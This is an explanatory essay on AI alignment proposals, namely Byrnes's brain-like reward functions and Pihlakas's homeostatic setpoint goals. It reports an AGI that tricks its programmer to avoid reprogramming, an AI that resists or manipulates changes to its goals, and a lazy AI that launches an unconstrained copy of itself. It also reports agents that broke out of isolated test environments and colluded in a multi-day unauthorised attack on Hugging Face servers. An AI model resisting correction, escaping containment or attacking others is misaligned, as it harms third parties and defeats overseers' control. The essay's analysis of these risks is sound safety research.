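# Alignment researchers on building AI with innate drives or homeostatic goals

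## What drives, rewards and homeostasis are

AI alignment is the problem of building an AI whose motives are the ones its designers intended. Some alignment researchers look to the brain for help. Animals have innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward and penalty. For example, pain is bad, and eating when hungry is good. Many of an animal's needs also have a level at which it has had enough.

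Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, asks how people could safely use "brain-like AGI", his term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI able to learn and do most of what people can) that learns and chooses by the same principles as the human brain. In the blog series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), he argues that its programmers would have to write the equivalent of innate drives, and that no one yet knows what to write. Roland Pihlakas asks what form an AI's goals should take if it is to stop when it has done enough. He proposed goals modelled on how living bodies regulate themselves in a 2017 blog post, and argued for them at length in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (January 2025).

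Researchers disagree about which motives an AGI should have. Some want it to try to do whatever its supervisor wants at the moment, while others want it to share the values of its supervisor or of humanity as a whole. In his chapter *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes leaves the choice open and calls an AGI aligned if it has the motives its designers intended, even one as narrow as inventing a better solar cell. He defines safety separately, by what the AGI does and whether a catastrophe follows. These views assume that a machine can have motives. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), Byrnes declines to say whether a sorting algorithm is "motivated" to sort numbers, because the machines he has in mind would want things in the ordinary sense, as a person wants to get out of debt.

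### Reward and what an agent comes to want

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes it as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action, then receives a number, the reward, and a description of its new situation. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Training adjusts the agent so that its total reward over a run tends to rise. To teach a robot to escape from a maze, engineers often set the reward at −1 for every step before it gets out. A run of 40 steps then scores −40 and a run of 12 scores −12, so training favours short runs without anyone giving the robot a route.

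A reward function can fail to capture what its designers wanted. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. Byrnes mentions a boat-racing video game in which the boat scored many points by spinning in circles while on fire. He uses "outer alignment" for a match between the designers' intentions and the reward function, and "inner alignment" for a match between the reward function and what the agent has learned to value.

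Inner alignment can fail even when the reward is right, so the textbook's statement that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward" is too strong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of randomly generated mazes. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the upper right corner. In another game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. A third agent, which earned reward only for opening chests, kept collecting keys it had no use for.

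*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these networks and finds several goals that depend on context: in some mazes the network heads for the corner, in others for the cheese. The maze agent had therefore not simply swapped one goal for another. These small networks in toy worlds show that a learned goal can differ from the reward, but they are little evidence of how much the two would differ in a system with much broader training.

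Researchers disagree about whether training makes an agent want reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and he argues that training does not automatically produce such agents. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner later specified that his essay concerns "model-free" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Byrnes holds that the brain uses model-based methods, so Turner's essay does not settle what a brain-like AGI would want.

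### Innate drives, setpoints and affect

Byrnes holds that an animal's innate drives make up its reward function. His chapter *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) lists what a small, mostly hardwired part of the brain does when the body runs short of food. It produces the sensation of hunger, starts to reward the rest of the brain for getting food, slows growth, lowers fertility and dulls pain. People form explicit goals, such as walking to the shop for bread, from their drives together with everything they have learned. *Two notions of a goal* observes that newborns have very few explicit goals (suckling is an exception) and acquire the others from feedback.

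Comparisons with evolution can cause confusion about drives. Langosco and colleagues treat evolution as the trainer and genetic fitness as its objective, so the human concern with food or love appears as a goal that training got slightly wrong. Byrnes instead treats the liking for food as part of the reward function and asks what a brain learns from it in one lifetime, so a drive in his sense is a starting point for learning.

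Some drives serve homeostasis. The physiologist Claude Bernard observed that living things keep their bodies in a steady state while conditions around them change, and Walter Cannon named this homeostasis. *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (Matthen, 2023) defines it as keeping a bodily variable at a set value, the setpoint. For example, when an animal's temperature departs from its setpoint, this produces an error signal, and the animal sweats or shivers until the error is gone. The animal may also act before an error occurs, as when it curls up in cold air.

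An animal can't feed itself by reflex, so hunger works through motivation. When stored energy falls, hormones signal to the brain, which generates a motive to eat. The animal may not act on that motive right away. For example, a professor who is due at a doctoral examination puts off lunch. Hunger is an imperfect model of moderation because, according to Matthen, the system corrects a shortage of fat better than a surplus, and the setpoint tends to drift upwards when there is a surplus.

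Affect is the general term for states that register things as good or bad for the agent, whether or not the agent consciously feels them. Affect and motive usually occur together, but they are distinct. Matthen cites work by Berridge and colleagues that separates "liking", such as pleasure in a taste, from "wanting", such as the urge to eat. Liking and wanting ordinarily strengthen each other, but addicts may crave a drug they do not like.

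### Four cases

A thermostat, a maze-solving program, a hungry rat and a person moved by a friend's pain have less in common than one might expect from saying that each has a "drive".

| | Is the drive built in? | Does it have an "enough" level? | Does anything feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, and the device learns nothing | Yes, the temperature on the dial | No |
| Program that earns reward for leaving a maze | The reward is; the program learns its goal | No | Almost certainly not |
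| Hungry rat | Yes, though the rat learns where food is | Yes, but a lopsided one | Very probably |
| Person moved by a friend's pain | In part, and how far is in dispute | No clear one | Yes |

Of the four, the thermostat is the purest example of homeostasis, and it has no real motive. It compares a temperature reading with a setpoint and switches the heating on or off. A goal with an "enough" level therefore doesn't require learning or feeling.

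The maze program's reward function is the artificial counterpart of an innate drive, because someone wrote it into the program. It isn't homeostatic, though, because a shorter run always scores higher and no number of steps counts as too few. The program may well compute estimates of how well it is doing, and those might count as "affect" on a broad definition, but few people would conclude that it suffers.

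A rat's hunger is innate, it subsides when the rat eats, and the food is presumably pleasant. Because these features occur together in the rat, it is a slightly misleading example for engineers, who could build any one of them into an AI without the others.

Distress at a friend's pain is harder to classify. Nobody is born knowing who their friends are, so much of the response must be learned. Byrnes still traces it to innate social drives, and notes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these drives even though they understand the world perfectly well. The distress fades when the friend recovers, but it has no setpoint, because the friend's pain can never be too low.

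"AI with drives" can thus mean three different proposals. Programmers could give an AI a reward function modelled on the brain's innate drives, which Byrnes studies. They could give it goals with setpoints, as Pihlakas recommends. Or they could try to build a machine that has affect, perhaps one that feels something when others suffer. An AI could have any one of these without the others. Byrnes imagines that a programmer might install a drive to increase a company's bank balance, which would be as innate as hunger but would never be satisfied. Pihlakas's goals, like a thermostat's setpoint, don't require feeling, and a machine that could feel pleasure might pursue it without limit.

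### Maximisers and instrumental convergence

The drive for a bigger bank balance is an example of an old worry about maximisers, agents that always pick the action with the highest expected score. In the best-known thought experiment, a very capable maximiser has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will towards anyone, but one more paperclip always raises its score, so it keeps filling warehouses, acquires more factories and prevents anyone from closing them. Nothing else counts for enough to make it stop. Pihlakas contrasts it with an AI that has the task of making 100 paperclips and can rest once it has roughly that many, provided its other goals are also near their targets. Participants in the debate over his proposal disagree about whether it really would rest.

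An AGI with the goal of curing cancer is more likely to succeed if nobody shuts it down or reprograms it, and if it has more money, more knowledge and more copies of itself. Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. Byrnes describes an AGI that is trying to cure cancer when its programmer opens her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, but rejects the idea because a cure would become less likely, and then considers tricking her, which it favours because it could continue its work.

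An AI could try to survive without having a drive for survival. Byrnes compares a person who wants to live because life is wonderful with one who is old, sick and exhausted but refuses to die before finishing a novel. Only the novelist wants survival as a means to another goal. A built-in drive for self-protection would be a separate hazard in an AI, and removing it would not remove the novelist's kind of motive.

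Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes that the second claim follows from the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An AI would cause a catastrophe, he argues, only if it wanted power so badly that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. This is a strong objection to inferring that agents will pursue something regardless of the harm just because it is useful. It is less reassuring as a prediction of how AIs will behave, because an AI would have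 to acquire values like Thorstad's from somewhere.

Part of his evidence that they would come with general competence is a conversation with the language model GPT-4o. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons, which shows that it can state the objection. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, a 2026 study that scores a language model's answers for talk of evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, cautions that such answers do not establish a corresponding goal inside the model. That caution also applies to reassuring answers like GPT-4o's.

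Byrnes does not think instrumental convergence is inevitable either. He argues that it arises when an AI has preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or years ahead, because gaining money or influence now can help satisfy them later. An AI without any such preferences would avoid the problem but would accomplish nothing notable, and a less careful company would soon overtake its makers. People have preferences about the distant future alongside other kinds of preferences, and they have produced science and a world economy. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could perhaps have a similar mixture, but someone would first have to work out how to give it one.

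## Steven Byrnes on how innate drives steer the brain

Giving an AGI a human-like mixture of preferences would require knowing how people acquire theirs. Byrnes starts by dividing the brain into two parts according to whether they learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem does, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and improve only with experience. It makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds the circuits that evolution hardwired, and some of these send the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

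On Byrnes's account, human and squirrel cortexes run similar learning algorithms but learn different things, largely because they receive different rewards. In his deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn. He thinks flexible intelligence requires the part of the brain that learns to be very large. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

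The Steering Subsystem can also produce behaviour by itself. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird, and makes them run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reflex out of the visual cortex. A newborn mouse's cortex hasn't learned to recognise anything yet, and the genes can't specify which of its neurons will respond to birds. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing, which for vision happens in a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus.

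The same obstacle makes human motivation puzzling. People want to get out of debt, but debt, like popularity and soy sauce, is a concept that the Learning Subsystem builds over a lifetime, so no hardwired circuit can refer to it directly.

### How a plan comes to feel worth doing

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors in the Learning Subsystem that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes the animal's current thought (a plan, a memory, something it sees) and predicts a quantity that hardwired circuits can use, such as a sweet taste or pain in the arm. The Steering Subsystem later supplies the correct value, and the predictor adjusts to reduce its error.

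When someone tries an unfamiliar cake, taste signals reach the brainstem, which responds to the sugar with a reward. The thought active at that moment is roughly "me eating this cake", so the Thought Assessors come to associate that concept with sweetness and reward. If the person thinks of buying the cake a week later, the Thought Assessors predict sweetness, and the Steering Subsystem weighs this prediction against the current state of the body. A favourable result makes the plan feel attractive and the person more likely to carry it out, but the same plan may have little appeal after a large dinner.

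Byrnes describes a hungry person who thinks of the carrot in the fridge. The Steering Subsystem rates the idea at, say, seven out of ten, and the person eats the carrot. The brain doesn't have to rank every possible food first. Reinforcement learning gradually makes the planning part of the brain better at coming up with ideas that will score well.

To a first approximation, the brain credits a reward to whichever thought is active, and it can credit the wrong one. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with flu. Credit also spreads from ends to means. Byrnes used to take out his phone to check Twitter, and after enough repetitions he reached for it without knowing why. An AGI that worked this way would have desires defined by its own learned concepts, which might not match its programmers'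 concepts, and the credit for a reward might go to the wrong concept.

### The salt-starved rats

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment in 2013 that shows why the predictors and the hardwired evaluation have to be separate. They repeatedly slid a metal lever into rats' chambers and then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rats' mouths. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had not tasted the salt since the drugs took effect.

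A simple learning program that kept one running score for the lever would have failed this test. Every previous encounter with the lever had been unpleasant, so the score would have stayed low until another taste of the salt produced a reward.

In Byrnes's model, the rats had learned that the lever predicted salt, and their brains reassessed how good that was. Seeing the lever makes a rat think of salt, and a Thought Assessor predicts a very salty taste. The Steering Subsystem combines this prediction with signals about the body's sodium. The result is aversion when sodium is normal, but when sodium is low, the same prediction produces a reward and the rat approaches the lever. This process doesn't require a setpoint in the strict sense, and in *Re SMTM: negative feedback on negative feedback* Byrnes doubts that hunger has one.

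The result counts strongly against the simplest theories of reward learning. It gives weaker support to Byrnes's particular circuit, because any system that predicted the taste and then checked the body's needs would behave the same way. Salt is also an easy case, because animals have taste receptors for it and evolution could build a drive from that existing signal. An account of moral motives can't rely on such a signal, since animals have no receptor for injustice.

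### From the brain to a dangerous AGI

Byrnes's argument about AGI has four premises. The cortex learns from scratch. All human desires come directly or indirectly from innate drives. A brain-like AGI will have a reward function that its programmers must write. Most reward functions they might write would make the AGI indifferent to people.

Many scientists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In his summary of the latest revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind has specialised modules that evolved. Others compare evolution to the early training of a neural network and think a baby's cortex can already do useful things. Byrnes attributes newborns' attention to faces, which looks like evidence against learning from scratch, to a brainstem mechanism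 that Morton and Johnson proposed in a 1991 paper. He accepts that genes determine the cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring, and denies only that they fill it with knowledge or skills.

Research on cell types offers some indirect support. In a 2023 preprint, Jonah Langlieb and colleagues classified cells from the whole mouse brain by the genes they express, and found remarkably diverse cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. One would expect this if those regions contain many separate hardwired circuits and the cortex repeats a more uniform design. But a count of cell types in adult mice can't show what a cortex contains at birth, and genes could in principle wire a small number of cell types into elaborate innate modules. The dispute matters for AI because, if Pinker's side is right, a programmer who copied every human drive might still leave out some of what shapes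 human motives.

Byrnes argues that all desires trace back to innate drives, including the desire for justice. Hunger strikes for justice suggest instead that reason can create motives and set them against the drives, and one senior funder of AI safety work confidently told him that such desires come purely from reason. Byrnes replies that if programmers permanently set the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it will make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. He also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting, sociality and aggression. He further appeals to Hume's law, which holds that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Without the Steering Subsystem, he argues, the cortex could only learn to predict its inputs.

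The rodent evidence is the most useful of these, though caring for pups is very different from caring about justice. The comparison with MuZero assumes that the brain learns in broadly the same way, which is part of what Byrnes's critics doubt. He also admits that not everyone accepts Hume's law. The words "directly or indirectly" make his claim easier to defend. On his view, a hunger striker's commitment may get most of its content from learning and reflection, as long as some innate social drive first made fairness matter.

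Byrnes doesn't expect programmers to avoid the problem by leaving the drives out. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur and brain researcher who also divides the brain in two, argues against catastrophic risk from AGI partly on the ground that a cortex by itself has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. An AGI would need a curiosity drive, at least early in training, and probably also a drive to pay attention to human language and activity. Otherwise it might spend eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Developers would add whatever drives seemed useful to them, but they would have no practical reason to work out how compassion and guilt function, because an AGI could be competent without them.

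Byrnes doubts that a good upbringing would make the choice of reward function less important, because a brain-like AGI would go on learning after it left its makers' supervision. He compares it to children who move to a distant city and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better, whether their parents like it or not. The comparison seems fair for behaviour that circumstances keep testing, but people also keep some things from childhood, such as their first language.

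Byrnes expects indifference because a reward function can work well for years before it fails. The bank-balance drive, for example, would produce useful behaviour until the AGI became able to borrow money or break into the bank's website. He sees no principled difference between a clever solution the programmers had not thought of and a loophole they would have wanted to close. Today programmers switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward function and try again. That stops working once an agent, like the AGI that was trying to cure cancer, can foresee the correction and trick them.

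Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Language models seem to support him, since they mostly do what people ask in a common-sense way. Byrnes replies that they tend to interpret instructions as a person would because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He thinks this reliance on imitation also prevents them from figuring things out far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AGI would learn from rewards, so it wouldn't have this limit, but it would also lack the tendency to interpret instructions as a person would. Byrnes would accept a safe AGI with a narrow, unhuman aim, but he doubts that anyone knows how to give even that to an agent that learns from rewards.

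### Two plans

Byrnes has had two general ideas for a solution since at least 2022, and he assesses them in the 2025 edition of his annual review, *My AGI safety research*. One is to shape the AGI's desires directly. Once the AGI had learned about the world, programmers would locate one of its concepts, such as human flourishing, and make thoughts of that concept attractive to it.

This would require them to read the AGI's concepts. Byrnes thinks careful study might make sense of any one entry in its model of the world, but there would be millions of them, changing as it learned. Pausing the AGI to re-examine the entries would again let a less careful company get ahead. New learning might also change the meaning of the favoured concept, turning a desire its programmers liked into one they didn't. He is also uneasy about a motivational system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

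The other plan is to work out how human social instincts operate and write something inspired by them into the reward function. Byrnes has sketched a circuit for compassion and norm-following whose outputs include Sympathy Reward, which a person gets from thinking that someone they care about feels good, and Approval Reward, which they get from thinking that the other person feels good about them. He argues for this plan by noting that people have these instincts and at least a few people turn out wise and kind. That success rate is low for a technology that might have to work the first time. Byrnes's biggest worry is that the instincts may have good effects only in an agent that, for as long as it exists, runs at human speed and lives among people who can hold it in check.

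Byrnes now sees the two plans as points on a spectrum, and he does not much like any part of it. Both have severe problems that may be unsolvable. At the end of 2025 he still did not know what would happen if someone gave an AGI human-like social instincts, and he made answering that question one of his next steps.

### Does the account apply to today's AI?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador discusses the same feature of the brain in his column for The Transmitter, *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). He argues that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and that building AI this way could make it safer.

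His example of what goes wrong is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test in environments meant to be isolated from one another. They broke out and began communicating, and roughly 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent objected in writing that they should not do unauthorised harm, but resumed work when another agent urged it on. Zador concludes that the agents knew the action was wrong but did not care. By his definition, a system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if that fact changes its behaviour.

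The few agents that walked away did care by this definition, so the incident may show that concern about harm was unreliable rather than absent. A stronger and more durable want might have stopped more of them. But durability doesn't help if the want is bad. A drive to increase a bank balance could control an AGI as firmly as hunger controls a rat, so Zador's proposal still leaves open what to write in the reward function.

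The Hugging Face agents are also language models, a class of AI that Byrnes's series officially leaves aside. Language models are the strongest AIs today, but he expects AGI to come from a different and more powerful kind of algorithm, closer to the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s. In 2025 he guessed that language models would stop improving before they reached AGI, but conceded that they had not stopped yet. In 2026 he judged that they were far from being able to, for example, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help. When pressed for a date, he tentatively puts superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years away.

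Some of what the models have done since then challenges his view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't get far beyond what people already know. It is weaker evidence about the company-building example, because a person took part in the proof and software can check a proof step by step, whereas a business plan may take years to fail. The attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked for, lasted for days. That is some evidence of sustained independent action, though on a much shorter scale than he had in mind.

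In the December 4, 2026 edition of his review, Byrnes writes that his main threat model is the same as it was in 2019, and that the learning algorithm behind human intelligence is "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (large language models). *My research agenda and work*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, predicts instead that developers will add continuous learning and better control over long tasks to language models, and that these models will probably be the first AIs capable of taking over. It adds that Byrnes's kind of AI could still overtake them.

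If that prediction is right, his map of the brain will matter less to AGI developers, but his worry about reward functions may still matter. Developers already finish training language models with rewards for helpful and harmless behaviour. Byrnes thinks the models obey with common sense because they learned by imitation, so by his reasoning their obedience should become less dependable as more of their abilities come from rewards.

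## Roland Pihlakas's case for homeostatic goals

Byrnes asks what programmers should put into a reward function. Pihlakas is more concerned with its shape. Many AI systems treat more of a good thing as always better, and he thinks this misdescribes most of what living things need, since too much food or warmth harms an animal just as too little does. He therefore proposes to score each of an AI's goals by its distance from a setpoint:

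Reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

For each goal, the program takes the difference between the target and the actual level, squares it and multiplies it by a weight *w* that reflects the goal's importance. It then adds up the results and makes the total negative. The best possible score is zero, which the agent gets when every level matches its target.

Suppose an agent needs food and water, each with a setpoint of 10 and a weight of 1. A reward function that added the two amounts would give 20 points both to an agent with 20 units of food and no water and to an agent with 10 of each. The squared formula gives −200 to the agent without water (100 for the surplus food and 100 for the missing water) and 0 to the other. Squaring also makes it better to spread a shortage across both needs, since an agent 4 units short of food alone loses 16 points, while an agent 2 units short of each loses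 8.

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already used such a distance in a model of animal learning, where the reward is the amount by which the distance falls. If the distance is squared and the target is 10 units of food, an agent with 4 units and enough water is 36 points from its target. It gains 36 points by eating 6 units and loses them if it goes hungry again. Pihlakas's formula instead subtracts 36 points at every step that the agent stays hungry. Both versions favour eating until the level reaches 10 and then stopping. The simulated agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), which can pass food to a partner, also have a drive based on squared distance.

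### Four claims about safety

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas claims that an AI with homeostatic goals would have to meet several needs together. An agent with plenty of food and no water gains nothing from more food, but its first unit of water is worth 19 points and its tenth only 1. He concedes that the agent can't keep everything balanced at every moment, because running between food and water after each bite would waste most of its time. The simulated agents in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) face the same difficulty, because their other levels run down while they stay at a rich patch of one resource.

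He also claims that the agent would rest once its needs were met, as in his example of an AI that makes about 100 paperclips and stops. Its score could never rise above zero, so no huge reward could justify doing great harm. Finally, the agent would accept correction, because its designers would build in the assumption that setpoints can change, and an agent at rest would have little reason to prevent a new task. Pihlakas would add goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators.

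He reports that his workforce-planning software has used goals like these for 15 years. That is good evidence that the formula is practical, but it doesn't show much about whether an AI with such goals would accept correction, because a scheduling program presumably has no way to resist its users.

### Having enough and trying less hard

Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal with limited effort. A mild optimiser that wants money stops early even though it would prefer more. A homeostatic agent with 10 units of food treats an eleventh as a harm and may go to great lengths to avoid getting one. Pihlakas calls homeostasis stricter than mild optimisation, but it is stricter only about quantity and doesn't limit effort.

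With diminishing returns, each extra unit is worth less than the last but always worth something. Pihlakas recommends them for things that an agent can usefully stockpile, such as money. In his research agenda of December 2025, he combines them with setpoints and expects the penalties for unmet needs to outweigh the gains from stockpiling. If the value of gold is the natural logarithm of the number of coins, a million coins are worth about 14 points, which is less than the penalty for being 4 units short of food. Such an agent wouldn't starve itself for gold, but once it had eaten, it would always go back to collecting coins instead of resting.

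People want AIs with open-ended goals. Byrnes observes that developers are trying to build AIs that can earn a billion dollars through creative planning. He expects competition from less careful companies, so moderate AIs would face that competition. Pihlakas's agenda lists the risk that AIs without limits might gain power over moderate ones.

### Guarding the paperclips

An agent can have homeostatic goals and still be a maximiser, because it can maximise Pihlakas's score. Suppose an AI has its target of 100 paperclips, but there is a 0.1% chance that it will end up 10 off, perhaps because of a thief. Being 10 off would lower its score by 100 points, so the expected loss is 0.1 points. The AI gains by guarding the pile as long as guarding lowers its score by less than that. If the guard cuts the risk to 0.01%, a better guard could still save up to 0.01 points, and the possible gain keeps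 shrinking as the risk falls but never reaches zero.

Guarding takes time away from the AI's other goals of keeping its food and water near 10. If guarding left it 5 units short of both, it would lose 50 points, so it wouldn't neglect them completely. But the squared formula penalizes small departures very little. If the AI were 0.2 units short of both, it would lose only 0.08 points, so it would still score higher by guarding if that removed the whole risk.

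Pihlakas recognises a version of this problem. He warns that an AI with too strong a safety constraint might devote the universe's resources to checking that it was safe, so he suggests giving the checks diminishing returns too. He also points out that someone who asks for 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the goal needn't require the pile to stay at 100. This is an improvement because the AI would have nothing left to guard after delivery, though it might still recount the paperclips many times before handing them over.

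The claim about bounded stakes also needs qualifying, because the score has a ceiling but no floor. An AI could face an enormous penalty for a goal far from its target. If the target is impossible to reach, the AI may devote all its attention to that goal forever. Pihlakas says the AI would then have to abandon some goals, so someone has to decide which ones.

### The lazy AI and its copy

The first commenter on *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that trying to limit an AI's effort directly, by making every thought and action slightly unpleasant to it, wouldn't work for long. A lazy AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin would find it too much work to build a fortress around them. But it could rent some server time and launch a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy would work tirelessly to make the number more certain. The commenter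 compares this to a person who can't concentrate at a desk job and takes Adderall, a stimulant. Giving the AI other goals wouldn't help, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress. Byrnes makes the same argument, with the same comparison, in his reply to bloggers who propose feedback loops as a route to safe AI.

Pihlakas replied that this could plausibly happen, and that he considers homeostasis necessary for safety but not sufficient. He denied that launching the copy would have no consequences for the AI, since people would hold the original responsible for what the copy did. He added that a properly designed copy would respect all of the original's goals, and would stop building walls when another goal needed attention.

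The threat of blame would restrain the AI only if it cared about blame. The argument about shared goals is more persuasive. A homeostatic AI would want its copy to have the same setpoints, because a copy that flooded the world with paperclips would ruin the original's score. The original would have no such reason to want the copy to be lazy. Setpoints should therefore survive copying better than laziness, but laziness was what limited the effort. Having several goals protects people only if one of them covers the harm the fortress does, and the programmers would have to think of that goal in advance.

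Another commenter likes the design for agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that can't make many copies of themselves. It seems suited to such agents, since only an agent with a great deal of time or help could easily build a fortress.

### Would it let people change its setpoints?

Whether a homeostatic AI accepts correction depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose its target is 100 paperclips and its owner wants to lower this to 50. If the AI scores the future by its present target, it would lose 2,500 points by ending up with 50 paperclips, so it has a strong reason to stop her. If it scores the future by whatever target it has at the time, it has no reason to resist, but it could then get a perfect score without working by persuading her to set the target to the number of paperclips it already has. Pihlakas wants an agent that neither resists changes nor induces them,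 but the formula doesn't specify how to achieve this, and he says the details still need working out.

Pihlakas argues in part that an agent gains little from planning far ahead if it expects its targets to change. That would help limit instrumental convergence, which Byrnes traces to preferences about the distant future. But a goal can have an "enough" level and still concern the distant future. Byrnes imagines Joe, a startup founder who learns that a mob boss will murder his two children in ten years. Joe's goal is limited, since he only wants them to survive, but he will still gather money, befriend the police chief and try to stay alive. He will also avoid anything that might make him care less, including Buddhist enlightenment. He does all this even though he gets hungry and tired like everyone else.

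An AI might still accept correction mainly because of the extra goals Pihlakas would give it, such as being agreeable, and those goals might have the same effect without setpoints.

### Do brains use setpoints?

Pihlakas's agenda cites biology as a precedent, since organisms have survived through homeostasis for millions of years. Byrnes agrees that feedback is important in the brain, but doubts that it usually involves a setpoint and an error signal. His main example is a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. This is feedback, because hunger leads to eating and eating reduces hunger, but it doesn't require the brain to store a target and subtract the actual level from it. Body weight could settle where the opposing influences balance, which some researchers call a "settling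 point".

Byrnes also rejects the idea that pleasure always comes from correcting an error. He argues that it is odd to say a beautiful view corrects a lack of beautiful views, even though it is natural to say a meal corrects a lack of food. He adds that he has eaten about 40,000 meals and still wants another. Pihlakas allows for recurring needs, noting that a need for novelty, for example, can be satisfied today and return tomorrow. An AI with such needs would rest only temporarily and would have a lasting reason to secure its supplies.

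Byrnes's doubt that brains have setpoints weakens the biological argument, but it doesn't affect the formula, because engineers can write setpoints into an AI either way. People may be moderate for other reasons, and Byrnes attributes much of their moderation to laziness and to social drives that make them want to follow norms.

### Learning to stop eating

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) tested whether standard learning programs can keep to a setpoint. The agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing food and, in some tasks, water. The homeostatic tasks penalised both shortage and excess. He used three common reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three kinds of neural network. Each combination had 100 trials on every task, with about a million training steps per trial. He also gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a single trial per task,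 without changing its weights. For comparison, he ran one agent that moved at random and another that followed handwritten rules.

These are the average scores when the layout of the grid changed between episodes:

| Task | Random moves | Best trained program | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food near its target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
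| Keep food and drink near their targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The programs that were almost perfect at collecting food did no better than chance at eating the right amount. When the layout stayed the same throughout, the best scores on the two homeostatic tasks rose only to −72.91 and −169.57. The handwritten rules can solve the tasks, so penalties for excess were not enough to make these algorithms learn moderation. The failure may have more to do with small networks and short training than with homeostasis. Pihlakas also saw cases in which DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, a pattern that average scores can hide.

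On a task with food that regrows, the random agent scored best because it found the food so slowly that the food had time to spread all over the map.

Pihlakas's November 2025 revision lists two future tests that are relevant to the disputed claims. In one, superiors would change their subordinates' goals, and the subordinates could obstruct them. In the other, an agent would choose whether to create well-behaved helpers or runaway ones, a situation close to the lazy AI's.

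### Language models that lose their balance

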